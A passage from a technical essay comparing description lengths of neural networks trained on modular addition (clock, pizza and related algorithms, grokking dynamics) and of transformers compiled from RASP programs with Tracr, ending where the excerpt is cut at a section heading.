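Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raises the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency does not increase it.

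The last row reports a test of the whole algorithm. Nanda and colleagues approximated every logit by a sum of five terms of the form α cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), one for each key frequency, and chose the five values of α that fitted best. This sum explains 95% of the variance in the 1,442,897 logits (113 for each of 12,769 inputs). Replacing the real logits with the fitted sum reduced the test loss to about a fifth of its original value.

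The fall in loss is good evidence that the network gets its right answers from the cosines. It also shows that the cosines don't describe the network exactly, since an exact description would have left the loss at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. They leave out small irregularities in the trained network that slightly lower its confidence in the right answers.

### The lengths of the three descriptions

Nanda and colleagues list the shape of every matrix, so the weights can be counted directly.

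| Part | Weights |
|---|---|
| Token embedding: 114 tokens × 128 | 14,592 |
| Position vectors: 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention: 4 heads × 4 matrices × 128 × 32 | 65,536 |
| MLP: 2 matrices of 128 × 512, plus 640 biases | 131,712 |
| Unembedding: 128 × 113 | 14,464 |
| Total | 226,688 |

As a rough check, *Modular Multiplication Transformer* by BurnyCoder lists about 230,000 trainable parameters for a network of the same shape. The answer table needs log₂ 113, or about 6.82, bits per input.

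| Description | Size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 226,688 numbers of 32 bits | 7,254,016 |
| Answer table | 12,769 answers of 6.82 bits | 87,087 |
| `(a+b)%113` | 9 characters of 8 bits | 72 |

The raw weights are about 100,000 times as long as the program. They are 83 times as long as the answer table, which is 1,210 times as long as the program, and these two ratios have different causes.

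The factor of 83 reflects spare parameters on a small set of inputs, as with Mingard and colleagues' 7-bit networks, and has nothing to do with addition. This network has almost 18 weights for every possible pair of inputs. The task itself needs few neurons. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, shows that an MLP with five neurons can add modulo 67 once the inputs are already on a circle.

The factor of 1,210 does reflect how compressible the function is. About 2^87,087 answer tables are possible for this task, but fewer than 2^73 programs are 72 bits or shorter, so only a tiny fraction of the tables have a program this short.

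A larger modulus makes the answer table longer relative to both the weights and the program. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks on addition modulo 401, changing only the sizes that depend on the modulus. Such a network has 300,416 weights, or 9.6 million bits, and its answer table grows to 1.39 million bits. The weights are only 7 times as long as the table, while the table is 19,300 times as long as the program, which still has nine characters. If the network's width stayed the same, the table would become longer than the weights at a modulus of around 1,300. Only regularity in the function would then explain the gap between the weights and the program, as in the largest-number networks.

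The program is the shortest known description of the network's answers, but it doesn't describe how the network computes them. A Python version of the clock algorithm with these five frequencies takes about 80 characters. Specifying the frequencies takes about 22 bits, because there are 3.8 million ways to choose five out of 56, but the choice doesn't affect any answer. Other researchers have proposed alternative explanations of how such networks work, such as the "pizza" algorithm.

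### Compressing the weights and the scores

Ordinary compression hardly shortens weights like these. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with the same layer sizes on the same task and compressed the weights with bzip2, a standard compression program. The size of the compressed files barely changed throughout training. Random digits left over from the starting values and from training took up most of the space.

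DeMoss and colleagues therefore used lossy compression. They rounded the weights and replaced large matrices with products of smaller ones, keeping the change in training loss below a set limit. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression. If the naively compressed files are close to the raw size, the smaller files are around 200,000 bits, still more than twice the length of the answer table. They describe a similar network that performs about as well on the training pairs. Their size isn't a weight description length, because the original weights can't be rebuilt from them.

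The logit function is much harder to compress than the answers. A list of all 1,442,897 logits at 32 bits each would take 46 million bits, over six times as much as the weights. The five fitted cosines explain 95% of the variance, which leaves a remainder about 22% of the typical size of the original. If that remainder has no pattern, using the cosines saves only about 2 of the 32 bits per logit. The shortest known exact description of the logits is therefore the weights, or a script that repeats the training.

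The cosines also fit some networks better than others. Nanda and colleagues trained six more one-layer networks on 40% to 90% of the pairs. The networks' average accuracy was 100% to the precision reported, so `(a+b)%113` describes the answers of all six about equally well. But cosines at each network's own key frequencies explained between 63.9% and 99.0% of the logit variance, depending on the network.

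Rerunning the training script also may not reproduce the same network. In *Grokking on modular addition*, 575-lab trained this kind of network twice with identical settings, random seed and training pairs. The network from one run used four frequencies and got every test pair right. The other used five and reached 99.84% accuracy, or about 14 errors. 575-lab attributes the difference to the graphics processor, which doesn't always add numbers in the same order, so tiny rounding differences grew over 40,000 epochs. Listing these errors would add only about 250 bits to the program.

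### How the rule forms during training

In 575-lab's four-frequency run, the network's accuracy passed 99% on the training pairs at epoch 136 but didn't pass 90% on the test pairs until epoch 10,017. Researchers at OpenAI reported this kind of delay in 2022 and called it grokking. A network that groks first fits its training data without generalizing, then much later becomes accurate on new inputs within a fairly short time.

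Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the final algorithm to see what happens during the delay. At each stage of training, they removed the five key frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs. This excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as it comes to depend on the rule. They also measured the restricted loss, keeping only the key frequencies, to see how well the rule worked without the memorized answers.

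The two measures divide training into three phases. During memorization, up to about epoch 1,400, the network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, up to about epoch 9,400, training and test loss stay flat, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall, so the network is coming to rely on the rule. During cleanup, up to about epoch 14,000, weight decay removes the memorized part and the test loss drops. The sudden improvement comes after the rule has formed because, until cleanup, the remains of the memorized solution spoil the answers to new pairs.

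In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda speculates that the model switches from memorizing to the rule because memorization becomes more complex as the number of training pairs grows, while the rule's complexity stays the same. Storing the 3,830 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, compared with 72 for the program. Weight decay penalizes large weights rather than long descriptions, but here both measures favour the rule.

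Several of the experiments fit this explanation. Without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, the network never generalized. With 60% or more of the pairs, it generalized immediately. For addition modulo 53, which has far fewer pairs to memorize, Nanda and colleagues had to make weight decay five times stronger than usual for the network to learn the rule. The amount of data needed also depends on the training method. Nanda and colleagues' network failed to generalize within 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% of the pairs, but DeMoss and colleagues got theirs to generalize with the same share.

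DeMoss and colleagues also found that the compressed size of the weights rises during memorization and falls as the network generalizes. Without regularization, the compressed size stays high and the network never generalizes. One would expect this if training replaces a list of answers with a rule, although the compressed weights remain far longer than a program for that rule needs to be.

### Competing frequencies

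None of this explains why a network uses particular frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained four other networks that differed only in their random seeds. Each used three or four frequencies, and the sets differed from network to network.

He and colleagues explain how one frequency comes to dominate each neuron in their network without attention. Each neuron starts with random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. At each frequency, the neuron's input weights and output weights each form a wave with its own size and shift, or phase. Squaring a wave doubles its phase, so the neuron is most useful when the output phase is twice the input phase. They show that the waves at a given frequency grow fastest when their phases are close to this alignment, and that growth speeds up as the waves get larger. A frequency that starts out slightly larger and better aligned therefore outgrows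 the others until it dominates the neuron. They prove this for small starting weights, mainly with squaring in place of ReLU.

This explains why each neuron ends up with one frequency, but not why the transformer keeps so few overall. In the network that He and colleagues studied, the 512 neurons together use all 11 frequencies available for modulus 23, whereas the transformer drops more than 50 of its 56.

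575-lab's checkpoints, saved every 100 epochs of its four-frequency run, show the selection happening in a transformer. Frequency 34 formed a clean circle in the embedding by epoch 4,100, long before the network could correctly add pairs outside its training data. Frequencies 21, 44 and 26 followed at epochs 8,400, 9,600 and 10,300. Others began to form and then died out, including frequency 25, which held 7% of the embedding's variance at epoch 12,000. After epoch 15,000, the circles hardly changed.

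He and colleagues also explain grokking differently for their own network, which they trained on 75% of the pairs. The network first learned pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, while its accuracy on the other training pairs temporarily fell to zero. It then generalized in two stages. In the first, the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply. In the second, weight decay dominated and accuracy rose slowly towards 100%. The weights were still growing overall in the first stage, whereas the transformer's were already shrinking while the rule formed, so shrinking weights are not a reliable sign that a network has begun to generalize.

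These analyses assume that waves are the right way to describe the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain why training on modular addition produces waves, using the statistics of the training pairs. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), Pracher, de Jong and colleagues compare competition between frequencies with several other explanations of the delay, and note that more than one mechanism may operate at once.

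An experiment on a transformer similar to the original supports the idea of cleanup. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the pairs modulo 113, using a different method for updating the weights. In all ten runs, accuracy on unseen pairs rose to at least 99.9% while the training loss increased, typically by a third. This increase was partly by design, because they gradually reduced a factor that multiplies all the scores. Without that reduction, the loss fell by 7% to 10%. The network still answered every training pair correctly at every check during this period, so the higher loss reflected lower confidence rather than forgotten answers.

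Kumar and Sankaranarayanan then fitted a new output layer to the network's internal activations, using only the training pairs and the eight strongest frequencies. In every run, the new layer reached 50% accuracy on unseen pairs before the network did, typically about 700 updates earlier. Keeping only those eight frequencies in the network's logits gave about the same lead, so the logits already contained the information needed to answer correctly, mixed with memorized terms that training had not yet removed.

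## Rival algorithms proposed for modular addition networks

Transformers can do modular addition by procedures other than Fourier multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found one by training transformers on addition modulo 59. One of their networks had ordinary attention and worked roughly as Nanda and colleagues had described. The other had constant attention, so its heads gave *a* and *b* equal weight for every input, and it used a procedure they named the pizza algorithm. Both networks reached 100% accuracy.

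### The pizza algorithm

In Fourier multiplication, attention heads do part of the multiplying by shifting their attention between *a* and *b*. Heads with constant attention can only add the two embeddings, so the pizza algorithm works from the average of the embeddings.

1. The embedding places *a* and *b* on a circle at the angles *wa* and *wb*, as in Fourier multiplication.
2. The attention heads average the two points. Because cos *x* + cos *y* = 2 cos((*x*−*y*)/2) cos((*x*+*y*)/2), with a matching identity for sines, the midpoint is cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) times the point (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)).
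3. The MLP doubles the midpoint's angle and keeps its distance from the centre. The result is |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| times (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))).
4. The output weights compare this point with each candidate *c*, which gets the score |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

After the second step, the midpoint lies at half the summed angle, or directly opposite if cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) is negative. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, which explains the name. Doubling the angle merges the two slices, because opposite directions differ by half a turn, which doubles to a full turn.

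For 70 + 60 modulo 113 at frequency 14, the points for 70 and 60 are (−0.468, −0.884) and (−0.914, 0.405). Their midpoint, (−0.691, −0.240), is 0.731 from the centre at an angle of 199.1°. Doubling the angle gives 398.2°, or 38.2° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of the point for 17.

The doubling requires absolute values but no multiplication. The expression |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| stays within 0.17 of cos 2*t*, and the same expression with the axes rotated by 45° approximates sin 2*t*. Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, because |*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*). Trained networks use more terms and get a closer fit. One network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 neurons for a single circle.

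In Fourier multiplication, the right answer scores 1 at each frequency for every pair of inputs. In the pizza algorithm, its score depends on the difference between the inputs *a* and *b*. The score is |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|, the distance from the circle's centre to the midpoint between the two inputs' points. The table compares these scores at the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' network.

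| Procedure and pair | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier multiplication, any pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pizza, 70 + 60 | 0.731 | 0.954 | 0.392 | 0.630 | 0.314 | 3.02 |
| Pizza, 70 + 66 | 0.014 | 0.731 | 0.152 | 0.042 | 0.877 | 1.82 |

At frequency 14, the numbers 70 and 66 lie almost exactly opposite each other, so their midpoint is nearly at the centre and all 113 candidates get scores close to zero. The network has to rely on other frequencies for this pair, mainly 35 and 52.

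Zhong and colleagues found a second remedy in their trained network. Each of its three main circles had a partner circle at twice the frequency, where numbers on opposite sides of the main circle lie close together. The partner adds −cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)) cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) to the scores, which favours the right answer where the main circle fails. By the end of training the partners had little effect, and the network still got 99.7% of pairs right without them.

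### Telling the procedures apart

Two procedures that give the same answers have the same accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues compared how changes in the embeddings affect the scores. The pizza algorithm adds the embeddings first, so a small change to the embedding of *a* affects a score in the same way as the same change to the embedding of *b*. Fourier multiplication multiplies the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*, so the two effects generally differ. The average cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the one with ordinary attention.

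They also kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embedding. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for Fourier multiplication. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and at certain differences between *a* and *b* it fell to zero, as the pizza algorithm predicts.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different mixtures of ordinary and constant attention. At width 128, the learned algorithm changed sharply from the pizza algorithm to Fourier multiplication as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to make this switch, probably because their MLPs could do more of the computation. One network of width 1,024 met the criteria for the pizza algorithm even with fully ordinary attention. Some networks fell between the two types, possibly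 because different circles in the same network worked differently.

Most trained networks fitted neither description cleanly. Among one-layer networks that got every held-out pair right, only 34% had embeddings made of nearly perfect circles. For networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Other embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

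### The MLP as numerical integration

Nanda and colleagues described the waves that enter and leave the MLP, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed numerically that it doubles the angle, but neither group explained how the MLP produces its output. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that both treated the MLP as a black box. They looked for an explanation in the weights of a constant-attention transformer with 512 neurons, which adds every pair correctly modulo 59.

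The network has four key frequencies, and most of its neurons respond mainly to one of them. The input to such a neuron is a wave with some phase φ. The neuron's output weights form a wave of the same frequency across the candidate answers, with a phase of almost exactly 2φ (*R*² above 0.99 at frequency 12). The neurons' phases are spread around the whole circle.

Apart from the neuron's overall size and the factor |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|, a neuron with phase φ therefore adds ReLU(cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) to the score of *c*. Yip and colleagues noticed that a sum of many such terms approximates an integral:

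∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), with φ running from −π to π.

Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. The total area of the rectangles is the score the algorithm needs.

The Fourier series of ReLU(cos *x*) explains why the output phase has to be doubled. The series is 1/π + ½ cos *x* + 2/(3π) cos 2*x* plus smaller terms. Here *x* is *w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ, so cos 2*x* is cos(*w*(*a*+*b*) + 2φ), which contains the full summed angle and a doubled phase. Multiplying the series by cos(*wc* + 2φ) and integrating over φ cancels every other term.

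In the trained network, the rectangles differ from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Measuring this requires running the network on every input, so Yip and colleagues also wanted an error bound they could compute from the weights alone, as in compact proofs. They split ReLU(*z*) into *z*/2 and |*z*|/2 and studied the second part, which does the doubling. Its curve has a slope of at most 2, so each rectangle's error has a bound that depends only on the rectangle's width and its distance from the neuron's phase. Adding these bounds, plus an allowance for phases that aren't exactly doubled, takes time proportional to the number of parameters. Brute force multiplies that work by the number of possible input pairs, 3,481.

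The resulting error bounds are 48% to 70% of the integral's size. They are informative, since a bound of 100% would be consistent with the MLP contributing nothing, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual error. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to account for this. The bounds also omit some contributions to the scores, so they don't certify the accuracy of the whole network.

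Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and 27 others had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. Of the 100, 78 also had clearly doubled phases at every key frequency, so the full pattern appeared in about half of the networks, although all had the same training setup. Across those 100 networks, the measured errors were under 10% for 82% of the network-frequency pairs.

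The first network's scores fitted the formula for Fourier multiplication better than the one for the pizza algorithm, with an *R*² of 0.98 against 0.86. When Yip and colleagues counted only the |*z*|/2 part of each ReLU, the pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85. They attribute the difference to a weaker wave in each neuron at twice its main frequency. Like the partner circles, this wave raises the right answer's score when *a* and *b* lie nearly opposite each other, which makes the scores depend less on *a*−*b*. A network can therefore run the pizza algorithm and still produce scores that look like those from Fourier multiplication, so a good fit to the scores is weak evidence about the mechanism, including in the original network modulo 113.

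### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these procedures are different implementations of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a calculation into smaller ones when the modulus has coprime factors. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, a set of equally spaced numbers, and the two cosets share one number.

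A wave can narrow the answer in the same way. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it takes the same value throughout a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, the wave takes similar but not identical values at numbers about six apart. McCracken and colleagues call a set of neighbouring numbers on the wave's circle an approximate coset. In their account, each neuron is active on one approximate coset, and the output layer adds up the contributions from several frequencies. The right answer scores highest because it is the only number that receives a large contribution from every frequency.

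The number of frequencies needed provably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, if the frequencies are random and the scores are sums of cosines. By the formula in the proof, six frequencies are enough modulo 113 for the right answer's score to exceed every other score by more than 0.6, with a probability of at least 90%. Modulo one million, 13 frequencies give a lead of more than 1.3.

McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and MLP networks with one to four layers on prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies the networks used grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. Replacing first-layer neurons with fitted single-frequency waves usually left accuracy unchanged, though deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in *a*+*b*. Modulo 66, networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, as expected if they imitate the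 theorem.

These experiments also bear on why the transformer modulo 113 uses so few frequencies while He and colleagues' network without attention uses all of them. MLP networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which is all there are. Adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why. A large lead for the right answer can't be the whole explanation. According to a theorem by Morwani and colleagues, as restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks with squaring neurons and enough width use all the frequencies when that lead is as large as possible.

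The claim of a common algorithm holds at a high level of abstraction. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of links that is the same whether the programmer stores its data in a linked list or a queue. Because a cosine is positive on half of its circle, any neuron that follows a single wave is active on an approximate coset almost by definition. The account goes further by predicting how many frequencies a network will use and which it will prefer. It does not specify whether the network multiplies the inputs, as in the clock algorithm, or averages them, as in the pizza algorithm.

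### Networks for other group operations

Addition modulo *n* and combining permutations are both group operations, rules for combining two elements in which every step can be undone. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn all such operations the same way, by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so Fourier multiplication is a special case of this method.

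As McCracken and colleagues recount, Stander and colleagues revised this account in 2024, when they found that networks trained on permutations under identical conditions relied on cosets. One way to divide the permutations of five objects into cosets is by where they send a chosen object. Wu and colleagues then revised both accounts with their own account of permutation networks, which they tested with compact proofs. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear for every group, but their experiments cover only modular addition.

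### Weights written from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down the weights of a modular addition network without training it, which should be possible if waves explain these networks. The network has no attention, and its neurons square their input. Each neuron has a frequency *w* and two random phases, φ₁ and φ₂. Its weight is cos(*wa* + φ₁) for the first number *a*, cos(*wb* + φ₂) for the second number *b*, and cos(*wc* + φ₁ + φ₂) for the candidate answer *c*.

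Squaring the sum of the two input weights produces several waves, including cos(*w*(*a*+*b*) + φ₁ + φ₂). When the output weight multiplies this wave, the phases cancel and leave ½ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). Every other term keeps a random phase. With 512 neurons, the useful terms add up to 256 for the right answer and roughly cancel for the others, if the neurons cover the frequencies evenly. The remaining terms add random amounts of about 23 to each score. Adding neurons makes the right answer stand out more, because the useful total grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number.

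Gromov reports that the same weights work with ReLU, though they need more neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves a version of this for an odd prime modulus, showing that the probability of answering a given pair correctly tends to 1 as the width grows. The explicit guarantee is very weak because it allows all the neurons to share a frequency at which the right answer scores only slightly above the next best. For modulus 113, it doesn't cover even one pair until the network has about nine billion neurons. If the neurons are spread evenly over all 56 frequencies, the same argument shows that about 58,000 are enough for some choice of phases to get all 12,769 pairs right.

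*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) gives an exact version that doesn't need randomness, with complex numbers as weights and one neuron for each wave. When *a* and *b* are different and the modulus is odd, *a*+*b* scores 2, 2*a* and 2*b* score 1, and every other candidate scores 0. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of many terms.

The weights of these networks take many bits to store, but a short program can generate them. For addition modulo 113, Gromov's network with 512 neurons has 173,568 weights, or about 5.6 million bits at 32 bits each. A Python script that fixes a random seed, draws the frequencies and phases, and fills in the cosines needs fewer than 200 characters, or 1,600 bits, if the numerical library counts as part of the language. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the storage needed for the weights but barely changes the script.

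Training produces weights similar to those in Gromov's formula. In his trained networks, the output phase is close to the sum of the two input phases, as in the formula, but the phases aren't independent. Training adjusts them so that the unwanted terms cancel better, and the network needs fewer neurons for the same accuracy. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* reports a qualitative match for a network of 5,000 neurons trained to add four numbers modulo 11. Exoo and colleagues show a neuron in a trained two-layer transformer whose inputs match Gromov's formula almost perfectly. Yip and colleagues consider Gromov's evidence too weak to show that trained networks use his algorithm, since weights that resemble waves could also be used by a different algorithm.

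### Function, mechanism or weights

The expression `(a+b)%59` exactly describes the function computed by every network that gets all pairs right, whether the network multiplies, averages, has weights from a formula or has never been explained. Because the expression is the same whatever the mechanism, it can't predict what happens when someone alters the network. If someone removes all but one circle from the embedding, for example, predicting which differences between *a* and *b* will cause errors requires an account of the mechanism.

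The pizza algorithm is one such account, and the integral completes it for the MLP. A program for this mechanism, like one for the clock algorithm, is longer than `(a+b)%59` and matches the network's internals only approximately. Researchers also have to establish it separately for each network, because results varied across Yip and colleagues' 151 seeds.

Neither kind of program describes the trained weights. In Yip and colleagues' first network, the main frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the input to most neurons. Even if the stored weights followed waves that closely and the remainder had no pattern, knowing the wave would save only a little over 2 of the 32 bits in each weight. The fitted cosines saved about the same amount for each logit modulo 113.

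## RASP programs compiled into weights with Tracr

Gromov's formula produces weights for a single task, but a compiler can produce them for any program in a suitable language. For transformers, that language is usually the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021).

### The operations of RASP

A RASP program turns a sequence into another sequence of the same length. Weiss and colleagues call such a function a sequence operation. A programmer solves a task by combining simple sequence operations. The table shows the main kinds of operation applied to the word "that", with 1 for true and 0 for false.

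| Kind | Example | Result for "that" |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | `tokens` | t, h, a, t |
| Built in | `indices` | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Elementwise | `indices*2` | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Elementwise | `tokens=="t"` | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Select | `select(indices,indices,<=)` | each position selects itself and all earlier ones |
| Aggregate | `aggregate(select(indices,indices,<=),tokens=="t")` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Selector width | `selector_width(select(tokens,tokens,==))` | 2, 1, 1, 2 |

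Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select operation tests a key at every position against a query at every position and records which pairs pass. The result corresponds to an attention pattern. An aggregate operation averages the values at the selected positions, as an attention head does. Selector width counts the selected positions and is a convenience, since a programmer can build it from the other operations.

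RASP programs for familiar tasks are short. To reverse a word, `select(indices,length-indices-1,==)` pairs each position with the one equally far from the other end, and aggregating `tokens` over that selection turns "that" into "taht". RASP computes `length` by averaging a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. For an input of length *n*, the average is 1/*n*, and an elementwise operation inverts it to give *n*.

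RASP excludes much that a transformer can't do. It has no loops that repeat a variable number of times depending on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on those two positions, as in an attention head. For this reason, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) treats a short RASP program as a sign that a transformer can easily represent the function.

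Weiss and colleagues could work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but they did not calculate the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler from Google DeepMind that does. It is meant to supply test cases for interpretability methods, because researchers know in advance what a correct explanation of a compiled model should include.

### Compiling a program step by step

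Lindner and colleagues' main example program calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It can be written in RASP as `aggregate(select(indices,indices,<=),tokens=="x")`, which has 49 characters. Tracr also needs the vocabulary (here a, b, c and x) and the maximum input length (here five tokens). It requires a marker at the start of every input and compiles the program in six steps.

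1. Tracr turns the program into a graph. The sources are `tokens` and `indices`. From `tokens` comes a variable called is_x, which is 1 wherever the token is "x". From `indices` comes the selection. The selection and is_x together give the output, frac_prevs.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. There are four ordinary tokens and five positions, and is_x is 0 or 1. These lists are always finite, because the vocabulary and the input length are.
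3. It translates each variable separately. An MLP computes is_x by looking up the token. An attention head computes frac_prevs: its queries and keys give a score of 100 to every pair in which the key comes no later than the query and 0 to every other pair, and its values copy is_x into frac_prevs.
4. It assigns these pieces to layers. The head needs is_x, so it has to come after the MLP. The architecture alternates between attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the result has four layers, of which the first and last do nothing.
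5. It lays out the residual stream, reserving separate dimensions for each variable.
6. It fills in the weight matrices, splitting each head into query, key, value and output matrices of the shapes that a standard transformer expects.

The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Six are for tokens (the four letters, the start marker and a padding symbol), five are for positions, and one always holds 1. The remaining two hold is_x and frac_prevs. For the input "xacx", the MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into is_x, and the head writes the running averages of these values, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, into frac_prevs.

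The softmax turns a difference of 100 in the scores into a ratio of about 10⁴³ between the attention weights, so the average is exact apart from rounding. The start marker scores 50, so the head attends to it only if it selects no other token. The model returns the number in the frac_prevs dimension instead of a list of logits, so the program describes the model's full output.

Tracr doesn't accept every RASP program. For example, it can't join two selections with "or". Adding their score tables gives 2 to pairs that pass both tests and 1 to pairs that pass only one, and after multiplication by 100 the softmax gives the 1s almost no weight. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, no other score table works when the two selections depend on different variables. A programmer can avoid this by merging the two variables into one that has a separate value for every combination, but two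 variables with 100 values each then become one with 10,000.

### How many weights 49 characters become

The size of the compiled model can be calculated from the shapes of its matrices. The count below assumes that each head is seven numbers wide (five positions, the start marker and the constant) and that each MLP layer has one neuron, which is enough to look up "x". It omits separate bias weights because the constant dimension replaces them.

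| Part | Weights |
|---|---|
| Token embedding: 6 × 14 | 84 |
| Position embedding: 6 × 14 | 84 |
| Attention: 2 layers × 4 matrices × 14 × 7 | 784 |
| MLP: 2 layers × 2 matrices × 14 × 1 | 56 |
| Output: 14 × 1 | 14 |
| Total | 1,022 |

The raw weight length is 32,704 bits, about 83 times the program's 392. This ratio is weak evidence about the program because there are only 1,364 possible inputs, the lists of one to five letters. A table of the final fraction for each list takes about 3,400 bits, roughly a tenth of the raw weight length.

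The number of weights grows with the vocabulary and the input length. With *V* tokens and *n* positions, the residual stream is *V* + *n* + 5 wide, and counting the same way gives (*V* + *n* + 5)(*V* + 9*n* + 24) weights.

| Tokens | Positions | Width | Weights | Raw weight length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 14 | 1,022 | 32,704 |
| 4 | 100 | 109 | 101,152 | 3.2 million |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1,010 | 1,079,690 | 34.6 million |
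| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,005 | 20,098,120 | 643 million |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 51,005 | 3.0 billion | 96 billion |

The program is 49 characters long in every row. With a vocabulary about the size of GPT-2's and inputs of up to 1,000 tokens, Tracr would need three billion weights to output a fraction. The answer table grows even faster. A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and only five positions allow about 10¹⁵ possible lists, so a small number of possible inputs no longer explains the gap between the weights and the program.

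### Where the extra weights come from

By default, Tracr stores a variable as a one-hot code, with one dimension for each possible value. The dimension for the current value holds 1 and the others hold 0. A thousand tokens therefore take a thousand dimensions, although ten bits are enough to tell them apart. Every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream has to be as wide as the stream.

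Each variable also keeps its dimensions through the whole network, even in layers that never use it. In the example, the MLP that computes is_x doesn't use positions, and the head that averages is_x doesn't use letter identities. Both still have weights for the dimensions they don't use, all of them zero.

Functions of two variables can require an especially large number of neurons. If both variables have one-hot codes, Tracr builds a lookup table with one neuron for each pair of values. The neuron for values *i* and *j* computes ReLU(*x*ᵢ + *y*ⱼ − 1), which is 1 when the variables have those values and 0 otherwise. Compiled this way, `(a+b)%113` needs 113² = 12,769 neurons, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained has 512. The two inputs and the answer take up at least 339 dimensions, so the compiled MLP layer alone has about 8.7 million weights, 38 times as many as the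 whole trained network. ALTA, a later compiler, can avoid this growth in size by storing an MLP layer as a sparse list of rules.

Layers that do nothing also add to the total. In the 1,022-weight model, the idle attention layer has 392 weights and the idle MLP has 28, together 41% of the model. Lindner and colleagues assign layers by rules of thumb that always give a correct order but sometimes use more layers than necessary.

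In this example, the program also causes some of the waste. RASP normally lets each position attend to later ones, so the program has to exclude them by comparing position numbers. In most language models, positions can't attend to later ones, and Tracr offers this restriction as an option. With it, a network built by hand needs no position numbers and can have a residual stream two numbers wide. The first dimension holds a 1 for "x" and a 0 for every other letter. A head with zero query weights averages the first dimension over all tokens so far and writes the result to the second, which the output weights read. This takes two weights for each token in the vocabulary plus ten more, or 18 for the four-letter vocabulary instead of 1,022. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes 100,010 weights, and the input can be any length.

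### The source code as a description of the weights

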